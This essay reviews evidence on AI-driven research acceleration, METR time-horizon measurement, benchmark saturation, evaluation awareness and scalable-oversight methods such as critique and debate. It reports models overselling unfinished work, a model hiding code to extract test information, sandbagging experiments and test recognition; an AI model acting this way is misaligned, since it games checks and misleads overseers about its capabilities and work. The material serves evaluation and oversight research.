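Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an assessment for which METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. METR's main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

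| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | METR on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they measured | Share of delegated tasks that agents finish unaided | Pace of the company's overall AI progress | Recent growth of the company's capability index against earlier growth |
| Result | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23% | No significant speed-up | About 1.9 times as fast |
| Who measured it | The company | The company | Outside evaluators using the company's data |

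### Why the results differ

OpenAI's figures are compatible with Google DeepMind's. A company's agents can double their success rate without making its models improve faster if something else, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, was holding progress back. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its activity figures for this reason.

The other two results are harder to reconcile, because both concern the overall pace of progress. The companies may differ, with Anthropic getting more out of AI. The choice of models also matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. Mowshowitz thinks newer internal models rule out that reading for Anthropic.

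METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR's two explanations are that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, and that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low. If older models could do more than their scores showed, part of the apparent acceleration comes from better measurement.

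*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Although METR went inside the workplace, its headline figure still comes from benchmarks. Models could be improving twice as fast at the tasks in the index and more slowly at choosing research questions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes METR's separate tests of public models, which also show fast progress.

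Outsiders can't fully check METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators report that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely partly on METR's judgement, though METR took no payment from Anthropic and was free to disclose that redactions had occurred.

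The access did show how much a company's public wording can leave out. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered a factor of two plausible, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which the public learned in November.

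### Can AI speed up research it can't conduct alone?

The failed research projects in the case studies do not necessarily contradict a doubling of progress at Anthropic, because the agents had to choose their own direction and nobody corrected them. The Personas agent, which settled on a weak method after five hours, might have done useful work if a colleague had spent two minutes telling it to look for better data.

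Staff at AI laboratories routinely correct their agents' work. OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks between February and July needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of its agents' output, and people still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue. With people making these decisions, agents that are good at engineering can save a researcher a great deal of time even if their judgement is weak.

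How much AI can speed up research depends on how much of research is judgement. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must work far more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute contributed a and algorithms contributed s, the old rate of progress was a + s. For that rate to double while compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to account for all the extra progress, so their contribution has to rise from s to a + 2s. The new contribution is three times the old one if compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, and 2.5 times if algorithms contributed twice as much as compute.

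Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model that weights the two equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same compute, tripling progress takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty with a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

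That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because METR's 2025 trial showed that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up, and because Cotra's figure is very sensitive to the starting estimate. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, the same calculation with equal contributions implies that algorithms contribute 1.8 times as much as before and that labour is about 3.2 times as fast, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

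The difference matters for open-ended work. To speed up research labour ninefold, AI can leave at most a ninth of it, or 11%, at its old pace, even if everything else takes no time. A 3.2-fold speed-up could leave up to 31% at the old pace. So the 1.4 figure is easily compatible with agents that can do the engineering but not the judgement. The doubling is plausible only if judgement takes little of researchers' time or if AI speeds that up too, perhaps by making it quick to try several ideas instead of deliberating over one. Cotra's model may also be wrong, since nobody has established that labour and compute matter equally.

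A shadow evaluation with a human supervisor would test this more directly. Researchers could give the agent an hour of guidance a day, and the evaluators could compare the total human time with the time spent on the original paper.

### Users' reports of oversold work

Guidance of this kind depends on agents describing their own work accurately. The essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) says that models oversell unfinished work when it is hard to check. The InnovationEval agents did much the same in their write-ups.

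A single user's report can be enough to show that AI models sometimes describe unfinished work as complete. For example, if a model skips half of the papers in a literature review and then describes the review as finished, the user can prove it from the files. Such reports are much more reliable than estimates of time saved, which require users to imagine how the work would have gone without AI. Reports can also alert evaluators to problems that their benchmarks don't cover.

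User reports can't establish how often AI models oversell their work. Users write about memorable failures more than routine successes, which makes overselling look more common, but they can report only the cases they catch. Suppose a model oversells 10% of its work on both easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks, and users catch 90% of cases on the easy-to-check tasks but only 30% on the others. They would then see overselling in 9% of the easy-to-check work and 3% of the hard-to-check work. Users report that overselling is worse on hard-to-check tasks even though they probably miss more of it there, so the real difference may be larger than it seems, unless they complain more about the cases that took them longest to discover.

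The reports are also poor evidence of why a model gave a false summary. The model might have detected that its work was incomplete, or it might have lost track of what it did, but the user sees the same summary either way.

Overselling can also distort the other workplace evidence. A researcher who believes a false summary will report in a survey that the AI saved time, and an AI judge that relies on the same summary may count the task as a success. METR's trials were less exposed to this because METR timed each task until the work had been through review.

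Records of what happens after delivery offer another check. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. One would expect this if much of the work only looked finished, but it could also happen if teams wrote more code than their reviewers could handle, even if the agents described all of it honestly. To distinguish these explanations, a company could pick finished tasks at random, have someone other than the user compare each agent's summary with the work, and report the results separately for checkable and fuzzy tasks.

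## How late evaluations notice new capabilities

Workplace records describe AI as people use it today. To follow progress over several years, evaluators need a measure that works for both weak and strong models, and the best known is METR's time horizon. In a report of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Rapid improvement makes measurement harder because tests become too easy sooner, which leaves evaluators less time to build new ones.

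### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR begins by finding out how long each task takes a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the AI agents, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs 4 hours and another 16, the task counts as 8 hours long. The agent then attempts every task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all, and METR fits a curve that predicts success from task length. In simplified form:

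P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%. If k is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean even odds of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

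METR also times people who are new to each task. According to the appendix to METR's original paper, which Witkin cites in *Against the METR graph*, the regular maintainers of METR's own software resolved some issues 5 to 18 times as fast as the hired professionals. At those speeds, a task that METR counts as two hours long might take someone who knows the project between 7 and 24 minutes.

### Too few long tasks

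A suite can measure a model well only if it contains some tasks the model can do and some it can't. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. Suppose a model outgrows those tasks, and the suite's only long tasks are ten that each take 16 hours. We can then estimate the model's horizon from those ten alone, with k set to 1.

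| Long tasks passed | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 16 hours |
| 6 of 10 | 24 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 37 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 64 hours |
| 9 of 10 | 144 hours |
| 10 of 10 | No upper limit |

Each additional task a model passes raises the estimate more than the last one did, so luck on one or two tasks can double it. METR faced this problem in early 2026, when its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

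Ordinary benchmarks stop distinguishing between models when the models' scores bunch together near the maximum, which evaluators call saturation. Lee's example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores had little room left to rise. Very weak models are just as hard to tell apart, since they all score near zero.

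*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that evaluators can compare models that never took the same test. This relies on some models having taken both an old test and a new one, because their results show how much harder the new one is. The method still needs at least one test that the newest models haven't saturated.

Longer tasks would fix METR's problem, but people have to do them first to establish how long they take. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Three attempts at each of 20 such tasks would cost at least $480,000, and some of those attempts would fail. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers could take a month away from their jobs.

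Changing the tasks can also change the estimates for older models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task suite by 34% in January and re-estimated 14 of the 33 earlier models. The estimates changed mainly because the tasks had changed and because results vary from run to run.

### Uncertain human times

METR calculated its original confidence intervals as if the human times were exact, although Witkin calculates that it had only about three successful timings per task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final estimates. The doubling time (how long the horizon takes to double) changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. An error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the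 horizons by a factor of 2.3. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, probably because the people who would have needed longest often don't finish.

Witkin argues that the doubling time may also be wrong, because the errors may be larger on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose models' measured horizon rises from 1 to 16 hours in 16 months, doubling every four months. If specialists would need half the recorded time for the one-hour tasks but only a quarter for the 16-hour tasks, the corrected horizon rises from half an hour to 4 hours. That is three doublings instead of four, or one every 5.3 months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which would cause a related bias, and has asked METR for the data.

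The curve also assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption using 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then rose steadily for longer ones. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. By Lee's figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes and OpenAI's o1 had one of 40, so a good part of that jump probably took less improvement than the chart suggests.

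Evaluators also have to decide how to count runs in which the model cheats. METR (2026) found a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with its standard agent setup. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it had to pass. METR's result for the model depended heavily on how it counted such runs. In the ten-task example above, suppose a model passes five tasks honestly, cheats on two and fails three. Its horizon is 16 hours if cheating counts as failure, 27 hours if the evaluator drops the two tasks, and 37 hours if cheating counts as success.

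### METR's November 2026 update

METR's new report extends the suite with tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

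In April, Lee could not tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical accident. The update makes an accident less likely. The estimate rose from 12 hours in February to about 40 in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. That is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. This is a rough check, because the February estimate had a very wide interval and the two estimates used different tasks. METR also had to estimate how long people would take on the longest tasks, and such estimates are usually less reliable than measured times.

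The results on open-ended work are less precise. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers judged. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It adds that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar. The accounts are hard to reconcile unless METR's bar was somewhat lower than real usefulness.

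The change over the year suggests progress that a count of useful designs would have missed. In a small sample, a count of zero is also weak evidence that a model can't produce useful designs. If a model produced ten designs and none was useful, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, since a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time.

Researchers can't calculate a doubling time from ratings such as "clearly below" and "borderline above". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures from about 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. But those measures rely mostly on programming and mathematics, and progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. The trend is therefore well established for checkable tasks,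 which benchmarks favour, but largely unknown for hard-to-verify ones.

### How far models move while a test is under construction

A simple model shows how fast progress turns into detection lag. If the time horizon doubles every D months and a new test takes T months to build, then by the time the test is ready, models can handle tasks longer by a factor of:

2^(T / D)

If the doubling time is 4 months and an evaluation takes 8 months to build, the factor is 2², or four. The table compares this with the 7-month doubling time that METR first published in 2025 and with the latest estimate.

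| Time to build the test | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2 times | 2.2 times |
| 8 months | 2.2 times | 4 times | 4.7 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times | 10.1 times |

Suppose the best model can handle 40-hour tasks when work on a test begins, and the test launches eight months later. If the horizon doubles every four months, the best model can handle 160-hour tasks at launch and 640-hour tasks eight months after that. A test meant to last that long needs tasks of more than 640 hours, or 16 working weeks. Timing even one person on such a task takes nearly four months, and the horizon almost doubles again in that time. For longer tasks, timing people directly can't keep pace with the models, however much money METR spends.

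Once a test is built, running it adds little to the delay. METR needs one or two weeks, during which the time horizon grows by less than 10%. But METR doesn't have the staff to test every model, and at one point it had no published estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

Evaluators could avoid the delay by building evaluations for the models they expect, but forecasts have been too low. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. Within weeks, Cotra thought this was much too conservative, given the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a larger miss, on tasks that a model solves without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, its authors had predicted a horizon of 30 minutes by the end of the decade, but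 GPT-6 Astra had apparently reached it by September.

Such misses can make a test easier than its developers intended, as happened with MirrorCode, a coding benchmark by Epoch AI and METR. The agent gets a program's documentation and a copy that it can run but not read, and has to write a program that behaves identically. Tom Adamczewski, the benchmark's main developer, intended it to be very hard, but he said on an Epoch AI podcast that models could already do many of the early tasks before it came out. One of these was to reproduce a text converter whose original version has about 16,000 lines of code. Adamczewski's very speculative guess is that this would take an engineer several weeks.

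MirrorCode can keep getting harder because software exists in every size, up to tens of millions of lines, and the original program supplies the answers. But this works only when the goal is to copy something exactly. For a fuzzy task of the same length, experts would have to write criteria and mark the attempts.

AI also helps build the tests. When pressed for a number, Adamczewski guesses that it makes this work twice as fast. If that cut the building time from eight months to four, models' horizon would double during construction instead of quadrupling. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, recommends starting with a small trial. If a current model solves the hardest sample task after half a day of effort, the team can drop the idea before spending months on it.

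### Gradual progress and sudden jumps

Evaluators can also notice an ability late because their test counts only complete success. In the 12-model comparison mentioned earlier, each model had three attempts at reproducing an experiment in which two programs debate what digit an image shows. One argues for the true answer and the other for a false one, and they take turns revealing pixels to a judge, which sees only six. Nearly every attempt failed until GPT-5, and by GPT-5.6 all three succeeded. Someone who recorded only passes would have seen the ability arrive in 2025, even though the number of requirements met, out of 14, had been rising since GPT-3.5.

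In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, that seemed to be absent in small language models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. An exact-match score gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit, so it can stay near zero while the model gets steadily better at each digit.

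The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must be right, and a model's mistakes are independent.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |

Going from 80% to 90% on each step hardly registers on the whole task, while going from 90% to 98% looks like a breakthrough.

The jump is still real for the person using the model. When o3 attempted the debate experiment, most of the code looked right, but in some attempts a missing minus sign made the lying program cooperate with its opponent. Such code meets nearly every requirement but is useless as an experiment on debate, so a pass/fail test is right to fail it, and nobody should rely on it. An evaluator who wants early warning needs to count the requirements met, because a high count means a working version may be close.

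However, partial scores have to measure the parts that matter. If research plans had better literature reviews and formatting every year but came no closer to a good central idea, a count of the requirements they met would still go up.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the elicitation gap

Even a good test can miss an ability if the setup around the model limits what the model can do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that created it, people could solve all of the puzzles when it launched in March 2026, while frontier models scored under 1%.

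In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and calls the test saturated. The model got this score in OpenAI's own setup. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that it scored 62.7% in the standard setup, which is the same for every developer. In November, ARC Prize verified a similar difference for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted for OpenAI's models.

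| Date | Model | Standard setup | OpenAI or adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Frontier models at launch | Under 1% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Comparisons between developers should use the standard setup, because otherwise they partly measure who put more work into the setup. But a determined user can adapt a setup too, so estimates of what a model could do for a skilled user should use the adapted one. In November, the standard score alone would have suggested that the model still failed nearly a third of the test.

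Elicitation in the strict sense probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because a setup built for one kind of puzzle may supply part of the solution. An evaluator could find out how much by trying the adapted setup on puzzles that its developers had never seen and that follow different rules. If the advantage persisted, the setup would be bringing out a general ability.

Such gaps are harder to find on tasks without clear success criteria. On ARC-AGI-3, a developer can try a hundred setups and immediately see which scores best. For research plans, experts have to read the results to compare setups, so evaluators try fewer and are more likely to settle for a poor one.

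### Models that recognise a test

An evaluation may also give a misleading result if the model can tell it is being evaluated. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study by Girit, Hariharan and Shor, in which AI agents explored 36 capability evaluations and 19 alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart. They often noticed that an environment looked fake or that a task was a trap.

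A model that recognises it is being tested might behave better than usual in an alignment test, or deliberately underperform in a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. Either would make the model look safer than it is.

The evidence that models recognise tests is fairly strong, but there is much weaker evidence that this has distorted capability scores. A model can tell two kinds of test apart without acting on the difference. Controlled experiments show that sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is possible. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, reported in 2024 that some models did worse on arithmetic after reading that a high score would lead to the removal of that skill. The researchers had designed the situation to give the models a reason to underperform, so the result provides little evidence about how often sandbagging happens in ordinary tests.

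Mild sandbagging would be very hard to spot from scores. If a model could solve 80% of a test but deliberately failed a tenth of those tasks, it would score 72%, and an awkward setup can easily lower a score by the same eight points. It would be more suspicious if a model failed easy tasks while passing harder ones of the same kind. Evaluators can also give a model some training on the task and see whether its score rises more than the training could explain. Both checks work best on tasks with verifiable results. On a fuzzy task such as writing a research plan, deliberately mediocre work looks the same as a mediocre best effort.

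### Safety rules that depend on measured capability

Detection lag matters most where a safety rule takes effect once a model reaches a certain capability. The delay model gives a rough estimate of how early the rule must apply. Suppose a developer tests its models every four months and needs two more months to analyse the results and add safeguards. If the horizon doubles every four months, it can grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, before the safeguards are in place. The rule would therefore have to trigger at about 35% of the horizon the developer considers dangerous.

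The rule must also cover how to treat uncertainty. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours and the upper limit was 66, so whether the model passed a 40-hour threshold would depend on which figure the rule used.

When in doubt, developers have sometimes chosen caution. OpenAI released GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent with extra safeguards because it couldn't rule out that they would help someone make a biological weapon, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Anthropic and Google DeepMind took similar steps with models released in 2025. Under this approach, a developer adds safeguards unless it can show that the model is safe, which it can't do with a saturated test.

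The alternative is to replace the test with opinion. One of Anthropic's thresholds was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic asked its own researchers whether Claude met this threshold, and they said no, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. They may well have been right, but METR's trials give reason to distrust such impressions, and their employer would have faced stricter rules if they had said yes.

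According to Cotra, Anthropic's newer threshold is met when overall capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's evidence shows that Anthropic already has. Mowshowitz gives an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 for METR's estimate of the overall speed-up, so the data fit either view.

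A threshold for the pace of progress adds a further delay, because nobody can measure a rate from one model. METR's estimate, for example, needed about a year of data. METR notes that Anthropic's researchers, who could see all the data, were also very uncertain how to interpret it.

### When benchmarks give early warning

Some critics think that benchmark results are ahead of practical ability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons, extrapolated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. With a doubling time of four months, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, so benchmarks would show a given ability about 20 months before it appeared in practice. Naam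 adds that the gap is growing, which would make that lead longer.

Some of this gap may arise because the companies and METR count different people's time. If the companies estimate how long a task would take their own staff, and people who know a project are 5 to 18 times as fast as METR's hired professionals, adjusting for that difference would reduce the gap for OpenAI to about 2 to 7 times. This estimate is rough because the 5-to-18 figure comes from a few issues in METR's own software. The remaining gap would still fit other evidence that models do worse on real work, such as the results Hong reported from Epoch AI's own tasks.

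Burnham also rejects the idea that a saturated benchmark has failed. A test that models solve on the day it comes out still turns a vague impression of progress into a definite fact about their abilities. Some tests also last longer. Burnham thinks models took two years to saturate GPQA, a science benchmark from late 2023, even though reasoning models arrived during that time.

Early warning of this kind depends on how much a job requires beyond the tested skill. Writing code that passes tests is only one part of a software developer's job, so a model can master it long before it can replace the developer. Breaking into a computer system has fewer other requirements, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and the code can be ugly or undocumented. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. For abilities like this, the time between a high score and a practical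 effect may be short, and a test that arrives eight months late could give no warning at all.

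## Experiments in helping people judge stronger systems

A harder test is useful only if someone can mark the answers. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge work they could not reliably judge unaided. Researchers usually test such a method on questions whose answers experts already know. A non-expert or weak AI model that doesn't know the answers assesses a stronger model's work with and without the method, and the researchers compare both sets of verdicts with the experts' answers. In 2021, Cotra called a version of this design "sandwiching", because the model's ability lies between the judge's and the experts'.

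People need help judging stronger systems because their approval is a poor guide to correctness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer trains a model to produce answers that people like. A wrong answer that a rater accepts gets as much reward as a right one, so training can make the model's mistakes more convincing. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites Wen and others as having shown that this happens.

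Talking to the model is also an unsafe way to check it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, world championship debaters and others in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, mainly because they could produce more information faster. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length. The experiments measured persuasion rather than truth, but if a model can talk a judge into a true answer, it can probably talk them into a false one too.

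### Beating simple deference

In 2022, Bowman and others found that people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggested that part of the gain may have come from people simply answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

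Suppose a model is right on 75% of two-option questions, and a person knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest. Alone, the person scores 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 60%. If they defer to the model instead of guessing, they score 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 80%. The pair scores higher than either would alone, even though nobody has checked the model's work. This advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person knows.

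Recchia and colleagues chose questions that their 192 participants were unlikely to know and that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Half of the participants read arguments for both answers before talking to the model. This gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong. In another experiment, participants checked GPT-4's answers by searching the web, and some also received research guidance from GPT-4. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

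### Critique

In critique, one model answers a question, a second model (or another copy of the first) looks for flaws in the answer, and the judge reads the answer and the critique. Saunders et al. (2022) and McAleese et al. (2024) found that such critiques helped people spot flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented flaws. Saunders et al. also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise.

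In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested critics on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A weaker model judged whether a stronger model's answer was correct. In the comparison condition, known as consultancy, the stronger model argued for its own answer unopposed. The table gives the change in the judge's score when a critic took part, with performance on correct and incorrect answers weighted equally.

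| Task | Answering model and critic | Judge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three pairings with large gains, the critic cut false passes by 7 to 10 percentage points and left false fails roughly unchanged. Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks its objections. For example, if the critic names an input that makes a program fail, the judge can trace what the program does with that input. In the other two pairings, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge checked much less on its own after seeing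 a critique. Five pairings are too few to rule out that the more capable models simply did better.

A single critique produced almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument neither helped nor hurt. Critique therefore takes little effort, at least where objections are easy to check. An objection to a research plan, such as that its data are unrepresentative, is harder to check because the judge has nothing to run.

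Methods for training better critics still tend to depend on known correct answers. *Critique-RL* (2025) found that training could make critiques more helpful while the critic's ability to judge whether an answer was correct lagged behind, so it trains the two skills in separate stages. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak critic helps to train a stronger model. But the method keeps a critique only if it is relevant and leads the stronger model to a correct revised answer, so somebody has to be able to recognise a correct answer.

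A very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) comes closer to fuzzy work. Four people rated a conference paper based on an AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have helped people see the paper's real quality, or it may have led all four to notice the same few issues. The trial can't show which happened, because nobody knows the paper's true score.

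### How debate is supposed to work

Debate gives the judge two opposing advocates. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the following game:

1. Two AI agents see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge decides who gave the most true and useful information.
4. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

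"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two agents, Alice and Bob, debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this one line of argument, but if both agents always choose their strongest reply, it is evidence about all the others, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening was better.

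The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. They replace the human with a fast program H that can check simple statements. By itself, H can answer only easy questions. If one agent may supply a piece of evidence x, the answer is yes when some x makes H(q, x) true, which covers every problem whose solutions are easy to check (the class NP). If an opponent may then reply with y, the answer is yes when

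∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

In words, Alice has some statement that no possible reply can refute. Each further round extends the range of problems that debate can cover. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a question far too large for it to check directly. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500. Bob asks her for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. These have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. They split that half again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check the additions and whether that number is prime.

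Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, the same one that later models had to reproduce in the 12-model comparison. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when the judge saw only six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% when it saw four. The judge was a program and the evidence was pixels, so the experiment didn't test whether misleading wording could sway a human judge.

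### When neither side can find the flaw

The prime-counting debate works because Bob always knows which half contains the error. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano tried debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate (*Debate update*). They built such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

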